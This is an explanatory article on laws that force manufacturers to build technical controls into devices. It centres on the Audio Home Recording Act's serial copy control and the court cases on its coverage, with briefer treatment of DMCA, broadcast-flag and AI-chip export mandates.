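# Laws that require manufacturers to build technical controls into devices

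## What a device mandate is and what it consists of

A device mandate is a law or rule that forbids making, importing, selling or exporting a device unless it contains a specified technical control. The control restricts what the owner can do with the device. For example, it might block certain copies on an audio recorder or limit where a television receiver can send a programme. Most laws about machines punish people who misuse them rather than regulating their design.

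The three main American examples come from copyright. Between 1992 and 2003, Congress and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephony, required copy controls in digital audio recorders, analog video recorders and digital television receivers. A court struck down the television rule in 2005. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress in December 2026, would extend the idea to export control by requiring a way to detect whether an exported AI chip (a processor that trains and runs AI models) has been diverted to a forbidden destination.

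One device mandate is Section 1002 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code, which Congress added in 1992 through the Audio Home Recording Act. It provides that "No person shall import, manufacture, or distribute" digital audio recorders that lack the Serial Copy Management System (SCMS) or an accepted substitute. SCMS is a set of marker bits that let a recorder copy an original but prevent it from copying the copy. A manufacturer breaks this law by selling a recorder without the required controls, even if nobody uses it to copy anything unlawfully.

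### One recorder, four arrangements

Three other arrangements can lead companies to sell much the same device, and they are easily confused with a mandate. Suppose a company makes a video recorder, and film studios add a marker to their films that means "do not copy".

An anti-circumvention ban is a law against breaking a technical control or supplying tools to break it. Under such a ban alone, a trader who sells a box that strips out the marker breaks the law, but the recorder company does not break it merely because its machine has no circuit that looks for the marker. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 is mostly law of this kind. Under section 1201(c)(3), as printed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, makers of electronics and computers need not design in a "response to any particular technological measure", so long as the product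 is not itself a circumvention tool. Seltzer (2006), in *Anticircumvention, Tech Mandates, and "Trusted" Systems*, told law students that if a copyright holder has used no protection, technology companies are free to build copying machines.

A private licence works through contract. The studios encrypt their films, and a licensing body gives the decryption keys, or the right to use its patents, only to makers who promise that their recorders will obey the marker. A maker that refuses to sign can still sell its recorder lawfully, but the recorder will not play the encrypted films. If a maker signs and breaks its promise, the licensor can sue for breach of contract. DVD players came to market under licences, and Seltzer noted that in 2006 Linux users still had trouble obtaining licensed player software. The licence's force depends largely on an anti-circumvention ban, which a company violates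 if it declines the contract and cracks the encryption. When *2600 Magazine* posted DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs, a federal court ordered it to stop posting and linking to the code, and the appeals court upheld the order. Together, the licence and the ban nearly compel a maker to sign if its customers own many encrypted discs, but a maker whose product never uses those discs has no obligation to the licensor.

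A voluntary industry standard is weaker still. Engineers from both industries agree where the marker sits in the signal and what a recorder should do when it detects the marker. A company that ignores the standard may lose some compatibility or the right to put a logo on the box, but it breaks no law or contract. Statutes can rely on such standards without making them compulsory. The DMCA, for instance, shields broadcasters from some liability for removing copyright information from a digital transmission if another party placed it in a way that departs from a consensus standard and the broadcaster did not mean to help infringers.

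A company cannot opt out of a device mandate. It may not sell a recorder without the required circuit, regardless of which contracts it has signed or refused or what its customers want.

Statutes mix these arrangements, which is partly why people confuse them. Section 1002 contains a mandate in one subsection and an anti-circumvention ban in another. The DMCA has a long ban and a single mandate, which requires analog video recorders to respond to the copy-protection signals of a company called Macrovision. A private agreement can also become a mandate. In the Congressional Record (1990), a sponsor of an early bill on digital audio tape recorders said it embodied a "landmark compromise" that the industries had already reached on serial copying.

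### The five parts of a mandate

Whoever drafts a mandate has to settle five things, and a mistake in any one of them can leave the control useless.

The control needs a trigger, which is a signal or condition that activates it. In the imagined recorder, the trigger is the studios' marker, and the control fails if the marker never arrives. The text of Section 1002 has this weakness. It requires recorders to act on copyright information but does not require record companies or broadcasters to send any, only that whatever they do send be accurate.

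A mandate also defines the covered devices, the products to which it applies. If the definition is narrow, manufacturers can put the same function in a product outside it. The DMCA's mandate applies to machines that record "on electromagnetic tape in an analog format", so a recorder that stores the same film on a hard disk is not covered. A wide definition affects people who have no part in the problem, so the DMCA exempts professional recorders. It also exempts the resale of lawfully made second-hand machines, so older recorders without the control can stay in use for as long as they last.

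The required behaviour is what a covered device must do once the trigger appears. A mild requirement still allows most of what the law's sponsors feared. The 1990 bill, for example, would have let the owner of an original recording make digital copies of it. A strict requirement blocks lawful uses along with unlawful ones. The broadcast flag, for instance, is a marker in a digital television signal that triggers receivers to limit redistribution of the programme. Bagley and Brown argue that its technical guidelines, which were meant to stop piracy, also restrict fair use, the copying that copyright law permits without the owner's consent.

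Somebody must also choose the technology and keep it current. Congress can name the technology in the statute, but then only Congress can change it. Congress can also leave the choice to an agency, but the agency may be slow or may lack the legal authority, as the FCC did with the broadcast flag. If the chosen technology is one company's patented system, that company gains a captive market.

The last part of a mandate is the penalty for breaking it. The DMCA lets an injured party claim between $200 and $2,500 for each unlawful device, so a maker that sold 100,000 recorders without the control would face a claim of $20 million to $250 million. A court can triple the award for a repeat violation within three years. Wilful violation for profit is a crime, with up to five years in prison for a first offence and ten for a later one. A penalty does not deter a maker that would lose more in sales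 by including the control, or a seller beyond the reach of the courts.

### Why legislators turn to compulsion

The copy-control circuit is meant to protect the studios from the imagined company's customers, who gain nothing from it. If the company alone installs the circuit, buyers who dislike it will choose a rival's recorder. Every manufacturer, even one that sympathises with the studios, therefore has reason to wait for its competitors to install it first.

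A single manufacturer that leaves out the control can also undermine it for everyone else. *Technological Counterparts*, a text on Harvard's internet-law site, explains that developers must try to secure content on every platform and coordinate across companies that normally compete, because a copy that leaks from one platform can usually spread to all of them without its controls. Protecting nine recorders out of ten may achieve little if the tenth makes unprotected copies. A mandate addresses both difficulties, because no competitor subject to the law can win sales by leaving the control out.

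This argument applies only where buyers dislike the control or don't care about it, and even there some people would rather leave the matter to the market. In *Expanding the Market's Role in Advancing Intellectual Property*, published by the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, Plummer (2010) argued that copyright holders should bear the cost of protecting their own works, by using new technology and selling different versions at different prices. Plummer expected "one-size-fits-all mandates" to stifle both the industry they are meant to protect and new forms of art.

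### Prescribing a design and prescribing a result

Plummer's complaint is a version of the standard objection to device mandates. Electronics change faster than law, so a statute that specifies a design will eventually require manufacturers to install something obsolete or prevent them from installing something better.

Defenders of mandates can reply that a law may require a result and leave the design open. Section 1002 partly does this. A recorder complies if it uses SCMS, which is a prescribed design, or a system that has the same functions and works with SCMS devices. It also complies if it uses any other system that the Secretary of Commerce certifies as preventing unauthorised serial copying, an option that prescribes little more than the result.

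Under the DMCA's mandate, a video recorder conforms if it does not record the protected film, or if its recording plays back with "a meaningfully distorted or degraded display". The maker may choose how to achieve this, but the duty applies only to particular Macrovision technologies. The statute gives the names of those technologies the meaning that the two industries commonly understood in October 1998. If the studios switched to a different signal, the mandate would not cover it.

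The Chip Security Act is less specific about what it requires. A version that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June calls for a mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. Under the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), either periodic inspections or location signals could qualify, and the Commerce Department would choose between them.

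The reply is a good one, but it has drawbacks. Somebody must decide whether a given design achieves the result, and a loose standard may let a weak design pass. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, makes a sensible point of this kind, that an owner can move the chips before the auditors arrive if inspections are only periodic. The technology also sets a limit. A copy control works only if the recorder can read the signal on the recording, so all makers must share at least that much of the design. This is presumably why section 1002 requires a substitute system to exchange information accurately with SCMS machines. The drafter has more freedom when a control does not depend on a shared signal.

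### The copyright setting

Film studios went to court before Congress gave them a mandate. In 1976 Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued Sony over the Betamax, a home video tape recorder, because some owners used it to record the studios' programmes off the air. The studios sought money from Sony and an injunction against making and marketing the machine, but nothing from the owners. Sony won at trial, lost on appeal, and won in the Supreme Court by five votes to four on 17 January 1984.

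In the majority opinion in *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc*, Stevens (1984) noted that the Copyright Act did not expressly make anyone liable for someone else's infringement. Patent law did, with an exception for sellers of ordinary goods that have substantial lawful uses, and he borrowed that exception. Selling copying equipment would not be contributory infringement, meaning legal responsibility for a buyer's infringement, if the equipment was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The test depends on what the equipment can do, not on whether most owners use it lawfully.

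The Betamax passed because of time-shifting, which means recording a programme to watch it once at a later hour. Surveys by both sides found that most owners used the machine mainly for this. Many copyright holders did not object. Representatives of professional baseball, football, basketball and hockey testified that they had no objection, and the two studios together supplied well under a tenth of television programming. The Court also held that time-shifting the studios' own programmes at home was fair use, because the studios had not shown that it was likely to harm them.

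Stevens ended by leaving any new rule to Congress, which might take "a fresh look at this new technology". After the decision, copyright owners could not expect to make a manufacturer redesign a general-purpose recorder by suing it, so they needed the makers' agreement or an Act of Congress. In its Internet Law Treatise page *Sony Corp. of Am. v. Universal City Studios, Inc*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, credits the ruling with protecting the makers of photocopiers, personal computers, CD burners and the iPod.

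Digital recording then made home copying a greater concern for the recording industry. Each generation of analog copying adds noise, so quality falls with repeated copying, but digital audio tape could make perfect copies. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Copyright and Home Copying* (1989), a study for Congress, found that home equipment already made "very good copies", and digital machines were about to spread. Another statement in the Congressional Record (1990) sets out the industry's fear that people who could make perfect copies would stop buying records, and the hardware makers' answer that home taping had been a stimulus. The Betamax evidence could not settle that dispute because it concerned analog tape and programmes that most people watched once and erased.

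### The main cases by date

Mandates for cars, televisions, phones and telephone networks, some older than the copyright cases and some newer, provide results to compare with these.

- **28 October 1992:** The Audio Home Recording Act takes effect and requires SCMS or a substitute in digital audio recorders.
- **28 October 1998:** The DMCA becomes law. Its Macrovision requirement for analog video recorders applies in full 18 months later.
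- **Late 2003:** The FCC adopts the broadcast flag rule for digital television receivers. A federal appeals court overturns it in May 2005.
- **15 May 2025:** Members of the House introduce the U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). By November it was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering for the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). It was not yet law on 3 December, when Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed the Senate Banking chair's first signal of support for a slate of chip bills.

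## The Audio Home Recording Act and its serial copy control

Digital audio tape (DAT) gave people their first practical way to record music digitally at home. A DAT recorder stored sound as numbers on a small cassette, much as a compact disc does. Record companies already objected to home taping on ordinary cassettes, and they expected to lose far more sales to the new machines because the copies would be perfect.

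The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Audio Home Recording Act of 1991* (1992), a report on the bill that became the Act, gives several estimates of the losses from home taping, but none was firm. The recording industry put its losses at nearly $1 billion a year. A survey commissioned by songwriters and music publishers put lost sales at about 322 million recordings a year, but it relied on people's guesses about what they would have bought if they could not tape. The Office of Technology Assessment surveyed 1,500 people in the autumn of 1988 and found that about four in ten people aged ten or over had taped music that year. Tapers also bought more recordings than non-tapers, however, and the overall effect on sales remained unclear.

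Record companies had first sought a levy on blank tape. According to The Christian Science Monitor, this "tape tax" passed one subcommittee and then failed. In 1987 the companies asked Congress to regulate the machines instead. A House committee amended a trade bill to require, for one year, an anti-taping chip in every DAT recorder sold, but the House passed the bill without the provision.

Two bills that year, S. 506 and H.R. 1384, would also have made the chip compulsory. The RIAA (1988), the record companies' trade association, told the Justice Department in a letter that consumers and retailers convicted of knowingly and wilfully importing a recorder without the chip would face a fine of at least $50,000 and up to two years in jail.

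### The Copycode test

The chip was half of Copycode, a system CBS Records had developed. In the studio, an encoder cut a narrow band of frequencies out of the music, centred on 3,840 hertz, a pitch near the top of a piano keyboard. In the recorder, a decoder compared the sound level in that band with the levels on either side. If the decoder detected a gap, or "notch", for about 15 seconds, it stopped the recording.

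Record companies and electronics makers each demonstrated Copycode at a joint congressional hearing in 1987. Senator DeConcini (1990), in *Digital Audio Tape Recorder Act*, recalled that Copycode had no audible effect on the music in the record companies' demonstration but obviously damaged the music in the electronics makers' demonstration. The committees could not tell which demonstration was accurate, so they asked the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), the government's measurement laboratory, to study the system. The RIAA and its main opponent, the Home Recording Rights Coalition, agreed to pay for the study, and CBS supplied prototype equipment.

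The committees asked whether Copycode stopped DAT machines from recording, whether its notch reduced the quality of the music, and how easily someone could bypass the system. Bell, Stenbakken and colleagues (1988), in *Evaluation of A Copy Prevention Method for Digital Audio Tape Systems*, found that Copycode failed on all three points.

To test whether the recorder would block music that carried no notch, the engineers played it 54 ordinary compact discs with 502 tracks. It wrongly stopped on 10 tracks in the first few passes. Replaying passages that had nearly triggered it raised the total to 16 tracks on 10 discs. Organ and violin recordings caused this error consistently, because music can contain natural gaps near the critical pitch. Mendelssohn's Wedding March was one of the pieces affected. An affected track might stop the recorder on one play but not on the next.

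The recorder often failed to stop when copying notched music. With one CBS encoder, it failed at least once on 139 of 150 tracks. With the other, it failed on 112 of 280. These counts overstate the failure rate for a single play, because the team usually ran each disc two or three times and counted a track after one miss, but they are still useful for comparing the encoders. The first encoder did worse because it switched its notch off much of the time, which left the decoder nothing to detect. The second kept its notch on longer, which removed more of the music.

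To test sound quality, the team played 87 people pairs of short excerpts and asked whether the two versions were the same or different. Listeners did significantly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing on 8 of the 24 excerpts, including 70 per cent on a passage of Prokofiev and 90 per cent on a synthesiser chord that the engineers had designed to expose the notch. On most of the others they did about as well as guessing. In a second test, 15 sound engineers, equipment designers and musicians, who could switch at will between versions of ten longer excerpts, identified the notched version 62 per cent of the time. Because the team had deliberately chosen music with plenty of sound near the notch, the tests show that listeners could sometimes hear the damage, but not that they would hear it on a typical record.

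Bypassing Copycode was easy. The engineers built add-on circuits for five methods, and all five worked. The parts cost about $100, and two of the methods had no audible side effects in informal listening. Designing such a circuit took a trained engineer, but a technician could build one from a diagram, so one capable designer could have supplied diagrams for everyone else.

Copycode's faults all arose because its marker was part of the music itself, a gap where certain frequencies had been removed. Other music could contain a similar gap, listeners could notice the missing frequencies, and anyone could hide the marker from the decoder by putting some sound back into the gap. Copycode's successor kept the marker separate from the sound.

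### From Copycode to the 1992 bargain

The House subcommittee that approved H.R. 1384 in August 1987 amended it to let the Secretary of Commerce withdraw Copycode if NBS found that it audibly degraded music or was easy to bypass. After the unfavorable findings came out in March 1988, the RIAA dropped its support for the system. It also warned that it would sue anyone who brought a DAT recorder to market, according to Stereophile's *DAT*. By December it was planning to search for a replacement, at an estimated cost of nearly $1 million.

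Even without a statute, fear of litigation kept DAT machines out of the main US consumer market, though some had reached the country through unofficial importers by 1988 (Hull, 2002, *The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992*).

In 1989 the record companies and the electronics makers reached a settlement known as the Athens agreement. Both agreed to ask governments around the world to require SCMS, which limits the copying of copies, in DAT recorders. The record companies set aside their demand for royalties, which the makers had always opposed, and the makers accepted a copy control. The first authorised consumer machines went on sale in the United States in 1990, two years before the law required SCMS.

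DeConcini introduced a bill in March 1990 to write the agreement into law. It left open whether home taping was legal. Songwriters and music publishers opposed it because it provided no royalties. They owned the copyrights in the songs, which are separate from the record companies' copyrights in the recordings, so the record companies could not settle on their behalf. Shortly before the Senate hearings in June, the industry announced a new type of recorder, the Digital Compact Cassette, and the bill's supporters disagreed about whether the bill covered it.

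On 9 July 1990 songwriters and publishers sued Sony for contributory infringement, the same theory that had failed against the Betamax. They asked the court to ban imports of its DAT recorders and blank cassettes. Sony had bought CBS Records, the developer of Copycode, in 1988, so it had interests on both sides of the dispute.

The suit gave the songwriters a place in the negotiations. In June 1991 all the parties agreed to combine SCMS with royalties and with protection from copyright suits, and the plaintiffs dropped their case. The new bill also covered digital audio recorders in general, not only DAT. The Senate passed it in June 1992, and it became law that October.

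### How SCMS works

The two industries had drafted a specification by February 1990, when Waxman (1990) put it into the Congressional Record as *Technical Reference Document for the Digital Audio Tape Recorder Act of 1990*. The revised version in the Senate Judiciary Committee's report defines each bit and how a recorder must respond.

When a player sends digital sound to a recorder over a consumer connection, it also sends inaudible data in blocks of 192 bits. SCMS uses some of the first 16, which the specification numbers from 0 to 15. Bit 0 distinguishes a consumer signal from a professional one, and a consumer DAT recorder must not record the professional kind. Bit 1 separates sound from other data. The copy control depends mainly on three further items:

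- **The copyright bit (bit 2, or the C bit):** A 0 means that the owner asserts copyright through SCMS. A 1 means that nobody asserts it, or that the material is not under copyright.
- **The category code (bits 8 to 14):** These seven bits identify the type of device that is sending the signal, such as a compact disc player or a DAT machine. There is room for 128 types.
- **The generation bit (bit 15, or the L bit):** This separates an original, such as a commercial recording, from a copy. On a DAT machine, 1 means original and 0 means copy.

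The recorder must read the category code to interpret the generation bit, because some disc-based products use the opposite values. Standard compact disc players cannot set the generation bit. They send a steady 0 in the copyright bit for a protected original, and alternate that bit between 0 and 1 several times a second if the disc is a copy of protected material.

A DAT recorder reads these bits and either blocks the recording or makes it and writes a two-bit mark on the new tape. The mark determines which bits a player sends when it plays that tape.

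| Incoming digital signal | Recorder's response | Mark on the new tape |
|---|---|---|
| No copyright asserted | Records | 00: unlimited further copying |
| Copyright asserted, original | Records | 10: no further digital copies |
| Copyright asserted, copy | Does not record | None |
| From a converter that cannot report copyright status | Records | 11: one further generation |
| Category code not in the specification | Records | 10: no further digital copies |

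The fourth possible mark, 01, has no meaning, and the specification forbids recorders to write it.

Suppose someone owns a protected compact disc and copies it to tape A. A friend then tries to copy tape A to tape B. Later, the owner copies the disc again, this time to tape C.

| Attempted copy | Copyright bit | Category code | Generation bit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original disc to tape A | 0 | 1000000 (disc player) | Not used | Copy succeeds; tape A carries 10 |
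| Tape A to tape B | 0 | 1100000 (DAT machine) | 0 (copy) | Recorder blocks the copy |
| Original disc to tape C | 0 | 1000000 (disc player) | Not used | Copy succeeds; tape C carries 10 |

The recorder marks the new tape but leaves the disc unchanged, and neither machine counts copies. SCMS therefore stops people from making digital copies of that tape, but anyone who has the original disc, including a counterfeiter, can make any number of digital copies from it.

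An analog source, such as a vinyl record, an ordinary cassette or a microphone, carries none of these bits, so the recorder cannot detect whether the material is under copyright. It treats the material as a protected original and marks the first digital tape 11. A copy of that tape is marked 10, and the recorder blocks any further digital copying from it. An analog source therefore allows two generations of digital copies, while a protected disc allows one.

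This rule restricts some people who have infringed nothing. A band that records its own concert through the analog input gets a tape marked as protected. The band can copy that tape as often as it likes, but nobody can make digital copies of those copies on a consumer machine.

The rule also leaves a way around the control. Someone with a tape marked 10 can connect the player's analog output to another recorder's analog input and copy the tape. The second recorder cannot detect the old mark, so it marks the new tape 11, which allows digital copying again. Because the sound has passed through an analog connection, the new tape is not an exact digital copy. This is an early example of the analog hole, the ability to copy protected digital content by recording its analog output.

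If a digital broadcast arrives without copyright data, the specification requires the receiver to label it as protected and original. This default partly makes up for a gap in the statute, which does not require broadcasters to send copyright information. It also means that a broadcast of music that is out of copyright is restricted in the same way unless the broadcaster sends a signal to lift the restriction.

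### Section 1002 and its penalties

Section 1002 makes this specification a legal duty, although the Act does not describe SCMS. The Act's text, as reproduced by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, has thirteen definitions, and none is for SCMS. An engineer has to look in the legislative record to find which bits SCMS uses.

The ban on non-conforming products covers recorders and also digital audio interface devices, which are designed specifically to send digital sound to a recorder. The control would fail if these devices dropped the copy-control bits, because a recorder can act only on the bits it receives.

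The Commerce Secretary has a role in both alternatives to SCMS. The Secretary must set up a procedure for verifying, at an interested party's request, that a system has the same functions as SCMS. A maker that uses any other design cannot lawfully sell the product until the Secretary certifies the system.

The section also bans making, importing or distributing devices, or performing services, whose "primary purpose or effect" is to circumvent the control. This wording clearly covers a box that only strips out the bits, but it is harder to apply to a converter that has a real studio use and incidentally removes them. The ban does not mention people who only use such devices or services.

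The U.S. Code prohibits anyone from encoding a digital recording with false information about the source's category, copyright status or generation. The ban protects buyers as well as copyright owners, because a company may not mark a public-domain recording as protected to limit copying.

Under section 1009, an injured copyright owner can sue for an injunction and damages, and a court may award up to $2,500 for each unlawful recorder or circumvention device. The version that the Judiciary Committee approved set damages at $1,000 to $10,000 per device, but it capped the ordinary total at $1 million and allowed up to $5 million more for wilful commercial violations.

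### Royalties in exchange for immunity

The songwriters' main gain was the royalty. The first company to make or import a digital audio recorder and distribute it in the United States owes 2 per cent of the transfer price, which is roughly the wholesale price. The minimum is $1, and the original maximum was $8, or $12 for a unit containing more than one recorder. Blank digital media carry a royalty of 3 per cent with no maximum.

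Two-thirds of the money goes to a fund for sound recordings and one-third to a fund for musical works. After small shares for session musicians and backing singers, record companies receive about 38 per cent of the total and featured artists about 26 per cent. Songwriters and music publishers receive nearly 17 per cent each.

In return, section 1008 bars copyright suits over the manufacture, import or distribution of digital and analog audio recorders and blank media, and over consumers' non-commercial use of them to record music. The Betamax decision had concerned video, and Hull notes that both sides claimed it as a victory in the argument about audio. Section 1008 made that argument much less important. Makers of ordinary cassette decks benefited especially, because they received the same immunity without having to install SCMS or pay a royalty.

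The scope of this protection is unclear. Hull points out that section 1008 bars lawsuits without declaring the copying lawful. The Senate committee gave modest examples, such as a copy for the owner's car or for a family member. Hull suggests that, read plainly, the section might also cover copies for friends, or for anyone who asks, as long as the person making them gains no commercial advantage.

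### A workable compromise or a burden on digital tape

SCMS was a weak barrier to anyone determined to get past it. Professional recorders were exempt, and studios could set the bits as they needed. The Senate-passed bill, printed in the Congressional Record's *Audio Home Recording Act* (1992), contained a detailed test for this exemption. A professional machine had to carry the letter "P" or the word "professional" on its packaging and in its advertising. Other factors included its price, its features, the shops that sold it and its buyers' occupations. The final Act has only a short definition and leaves the requirements to the Commerce Secretary. Neither version bars the public from buying professional recorders.

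Traders also sold devices that removed or changed the bits, despite the ban on circumvention. This was fairly simple because the bits were unencrypted and separate from the music, in positions published in the specification. Keeping them out of the sound avoided the damage that Copycode caused to the music, but it also meant that they could be altered without affecting the music.

The government never put SCMS through the kind of test that Copycode had failed. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (formerly NBS) reviewed the specification in March 1992. It certified that SCMS had the intended functions and said it knew of no conflict with existing standards or technology. In its letter, it did not address how easily someone could bypass the system.

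The imperfections of SCMS perhaps mattered less once royalties were part of the arrangement. SCMS could discourage casual copying between friends, and the royalties would bring copyright owners some money for the copying that continued. The parties treated the arrangement as a good settlement. John Roach, chairman of the electronics company Tandy, told the Senate that protection from infringement suits would let his company think more about marketing and less about litigation. The recording industry, the music publishers and the National Consumers League also supported the bill. Hull describes the Act as a near-perfect example of a law that gives every party an economic reward.

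The case against SCMS is that it made a new and expensive machine less useful than its buyers expected. A DAT owner could not make a digital copy of a friend's tape, and might face the same restriction on copies of his own recordings. An ordinary cassette deck would copy anything, with some loss of quality. Digital tape recorders never became popular with American consumers, and the royalties were disappointingly small.

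SCMS probably caused little of that failure. The threat of lawsuits had kept DAT out of American shops until 1990, and the songwriters' suit then added uncertainty. Hull adds that most of the major record companies released only a few classical titles on DAT, so buyers had little to play besides home recordings. By 1992 Sony had dropped its plans for DAT as a consumer music format in favour of the MiniDisc, a small recordable disc.

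The MiniDisc and the Digital Compact Cassette also sold poorly, but both had SCMS, so their sales cannot show how well a recorder without it would have sold. DAT did succeed in computer data storage, where the copy control did not apply. However, those buyers wanted cheap storage, so their choice is weak evidence of what music listeners would have bought.

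## How the definition of a recording device left out computers

The Audio Home Recording Act regulates "digital audio recording devices", a term that Congress defined using two other defined terms. The resulting definition exempted personal computers, which people soon used for much of the copying that the Act was meant to control.

### How the definitions fit together

Section 1001, as printed in Stanford's *Digital Audio Recording Devices and Media*, defines a digital audio recording device as a product of a type that companies commonly distribute to individuals for their own use. It must be able to make a "digital audio copied recording" for private use, and its digital recording function must be "designed or marketed for the primary purpose of" making one. A recorder can still qualify if it is part of a larger product, such as a stereo system. Professional models, dictation machines and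 answering machines are exempt.

A digital audio copied recording is a digital reproduction of a "digital musical recording", made either directly from "another digital musical recording" or indirectly from a transmission such as a radio broadcast.

A digital musical recording is a physical object, not a song or a computer file. It must hold "only sounds" in digital form, apart from incidental material, which the Act defines as relatively minor material related to the sounds. A compact disc that also carries its track titles would qualify. An object does not qualify if it holds only spoken words, or if it holds a computer program that does more than help play the sounds.

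A DAT recorder copying a compact disc meets every condition, because the disc and the tape both hold only music and making such copies is the machine's main purpose. If a digital machine fails any of the conditions, its maker owes no royalty and doesn't have to include a copy control, but the maker and users also don't get the Act's immunity from copyright suits.

The definitions therefore depend on the objects a machine copies from and to, as well as on the machine. This made little practical difference in 1992, because the tapes and discs people used for music held nothing else. A computer's hard drive, however, holds music alongside programs and other files.

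### The Rio

In 1998 the RIAA and the Alliance of Artists and Recording Companies (AARC), which collects royalties under the Act for performers and record companies, sued Diamond Multimedia over the Rio. The Rio was a portable player that held about an hour of music as MP3 files, which compressed audio to about a twelfth of its original size.

The owner copied music from a compact disc or the internet to a computer's hard drive, then used Diamond's software to copy it to the Rio through a cable. The Rio's only output was an analog signal to the headphones, so it could not send a digital file to another device. The owner could, however, move a memory card from one Rio to another.

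The record companies argued that the Rio was a covered device and that Diamond had neither included SCMS nor paid royalties. The trial judge refused to halt sales while the case continued. According to Hull, the judge thought the Rio met the definition, but that adding SCMS to a machine with no digital output would achieve nothing and that royalties could compensate for any harm.

The appeals court reached the same result in June 1999 on the broader ground that the Act did not apply to the Rio at all. Writing for the court in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, O'Scannlain (1999) first reasoned that the Rio was not copying a digital musical recording, because it copied from a hard drive. A hard drive ordinarily holds word processors, databases and other material unrelated to music, so it fails the "only sounds" test. It also falls under the exclusion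 for objects containing computer programs.

The RIAA replied that Congress had meant the exclusion only to let people copy programs. A House report gave this reading some support, describing the change as an exemption for "talking books and computer programs". O'Scannlain answered that the text excludes physical objects containing programs, so it excludes everything on those objects, including songs.

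The trial judge had worried that this reading would make the Act ineffective, since any recorder could avoid regulation if the music passed briefly through a computer. O'Scannlain conceded that this might be true, but wrote that "the Act seems to have been expressly designed to create this loophole".

That conclusion depended on the computer's legal status. A personal computer can copy music, but its recording function exists mainly to store programs and data, so it fails the primary-purpose test and does not need SCMS. MP3 files also generally carried no copyright or generation codes. Music could lose its SCMS codes by passing through a computer, which O'Scannlain compared to laundering.

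The record companies' last argument relied on the words "indirectly from a transmission". Someone could record a radio broadcast on digital tape, load the recording onto a computer and then copy it to the Rio. The RIAA called this an indirect copy of a transmission. O'Scannlain thought this reading was absurd, because the Act would then regulate second-hand copies of a broadcast but not recordings made straight from the radio. He read the phrase as covering a machine that records the broadcast itself, which the Rio could not do.

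Other companies had MP3 players nearly ready in 1998 but held them back during the lawsuit, according to a Billboard report that Hull quotes. After the ruling, the Act was no longer an obstacle to players that took their music from a computer. Apple introduced the iPod in 2001 and sold 32 million in 2005, according to Jacobson's *Now Playing on an iPod Near You*.

Computer users gained less than the makers of portable players. In the 2001 case against Napster, a music file-sharing service, the same appeals court held that the Act's immunity did not cover downloading MP3 files to a hard drive.

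### Recorders in cars

In 2014 the AARC sued General Motors, Ford, Fiat Chrysler's American company and three of their suppliers. The companies' in-car entertainment systems could copy a driver's compact discs onto a built-in hard drive, so the music would play without the disc. The AARC said the companies owed royalties and should have included a copy control.

Unlike the Rio, which fell outside the law because it copied music from a computer's hard drive, these systems copied from compact discs, which plainly were digital musical recordings. They stored the copies on a hard drive, so the case depended on whether the copy also had to be an object containing only sounds.

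The federal appeals court in Washington held that the copy a device makes must itself be a digital musical recording. Writing for the court in *Alliance of Artists and Recording Companies, Inc. v. DENSO International America, Inc*, Edwards (2020) relied on the Act's description of a copy made from "another digital musical recording", because "another" ordinarily means one more of the same kind. The rest of the Act fitted this reading. Its immunity protects consumers who make "digital musical recordings" and mentions no other sort of digital copy.

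The AARC argued that "another" was left over from an earlier draft, which had used the term "phonorecord". A phonorecord is an object containing sounds, whatever else it contains, so "another" had imposed no real limit in that draft. The AARC said Congress later switched to the narrower term "digital musical recording" to restrict what a machine copied from, and overlooked the effect on what it copied to. It also pointed to a phrase requiring the copy to be in digital format, which would be redundant if the copy already had to be a digital musical recording. Edwards agreed that the phrase was redundant, but he found it easier to believe that Congress had left in unnecessary words than that it had not meant a word present from the first draft.

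The hard drives held more than music. Those in Ford's system, for example, contained maps, climate-display software, satellite radio software and a program for the rear-view camera. The AARC argued as a fallback that the systems stored songs in a separate partition, a section of the drive that software treats as its own drive. Edwards assumed that these partitions held only music but ruled that the relevant object was the whole disk. He reasoned that if a court could look only at the part of a disk that held music, almost any object containing music would pass the "only sounds" test.

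The car companies won on 28 January 2020, although claims about flash memory in some General Motors cars were still before the trial court. Edwards adopted the earlier court's view of hard drives but took no position on whether that court had been right to exempt the Rio.

The table shows how the definitions apply to four machines.

| Machine | Main purpose is copying music | Source holds only sounds | Copy holds only sounds | Covered |
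|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAT recorder copying a compact disc | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Personal computer copying a compact disc to its hard drive | No | Yes | No | No |
| Rio copying from a computer | Appeals court did not decide | No | Appeals court did not decide | No |
| In-car system copying a compact disc to its hard drive | Appeals court did not decide | Yes | No | No |

### What the Act collected

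Royalty receipts give a rough measure of how much recording equipment the Act covered. Hull reports the Copyright Office's figures for the early years, though the Office collected royalties for only one quarter of 1992.

| Year | Royalties collected |
|---|---|
| 1992 | $118,227 |
| 1993 | $517,581 |
| 1994 | $520,505 |
| 1995 | $468,890 |
| 1996 | $370,993 |
| 1997 | $878,358 |
| 1998 | $1,449,806 |
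| 1999 | $3,408,610 |
| 2000 | $5,425,765 |

The total for the whole period is about $13 million. Copyright owners had expected to collect about $100 million a year by 2002 because they assumed that digital recorders and blank media would replace the analog ones people were buying in 1990.

The receipts also give an upper limit on early sales of digital tape recorders. Makers and importers owed at least $1 per machine, so they cannot have paid on more than about 518,000 machines of all types in 1993, even if none of the money came from blank media. If every machine had been expensive enough to owe the $8 maximum, the receipts would cover fewer than 65,000. By comparison, Americans bought about 1.66 million cassette recorders in 1992.

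Hull linked the later growth to recorders that copied music onto compact discs. Stand-alone versions clearly met the definition, and by 2000 most were cheap enough that the royalty was about $6 each. In 2002 he expected them to revive the Act.

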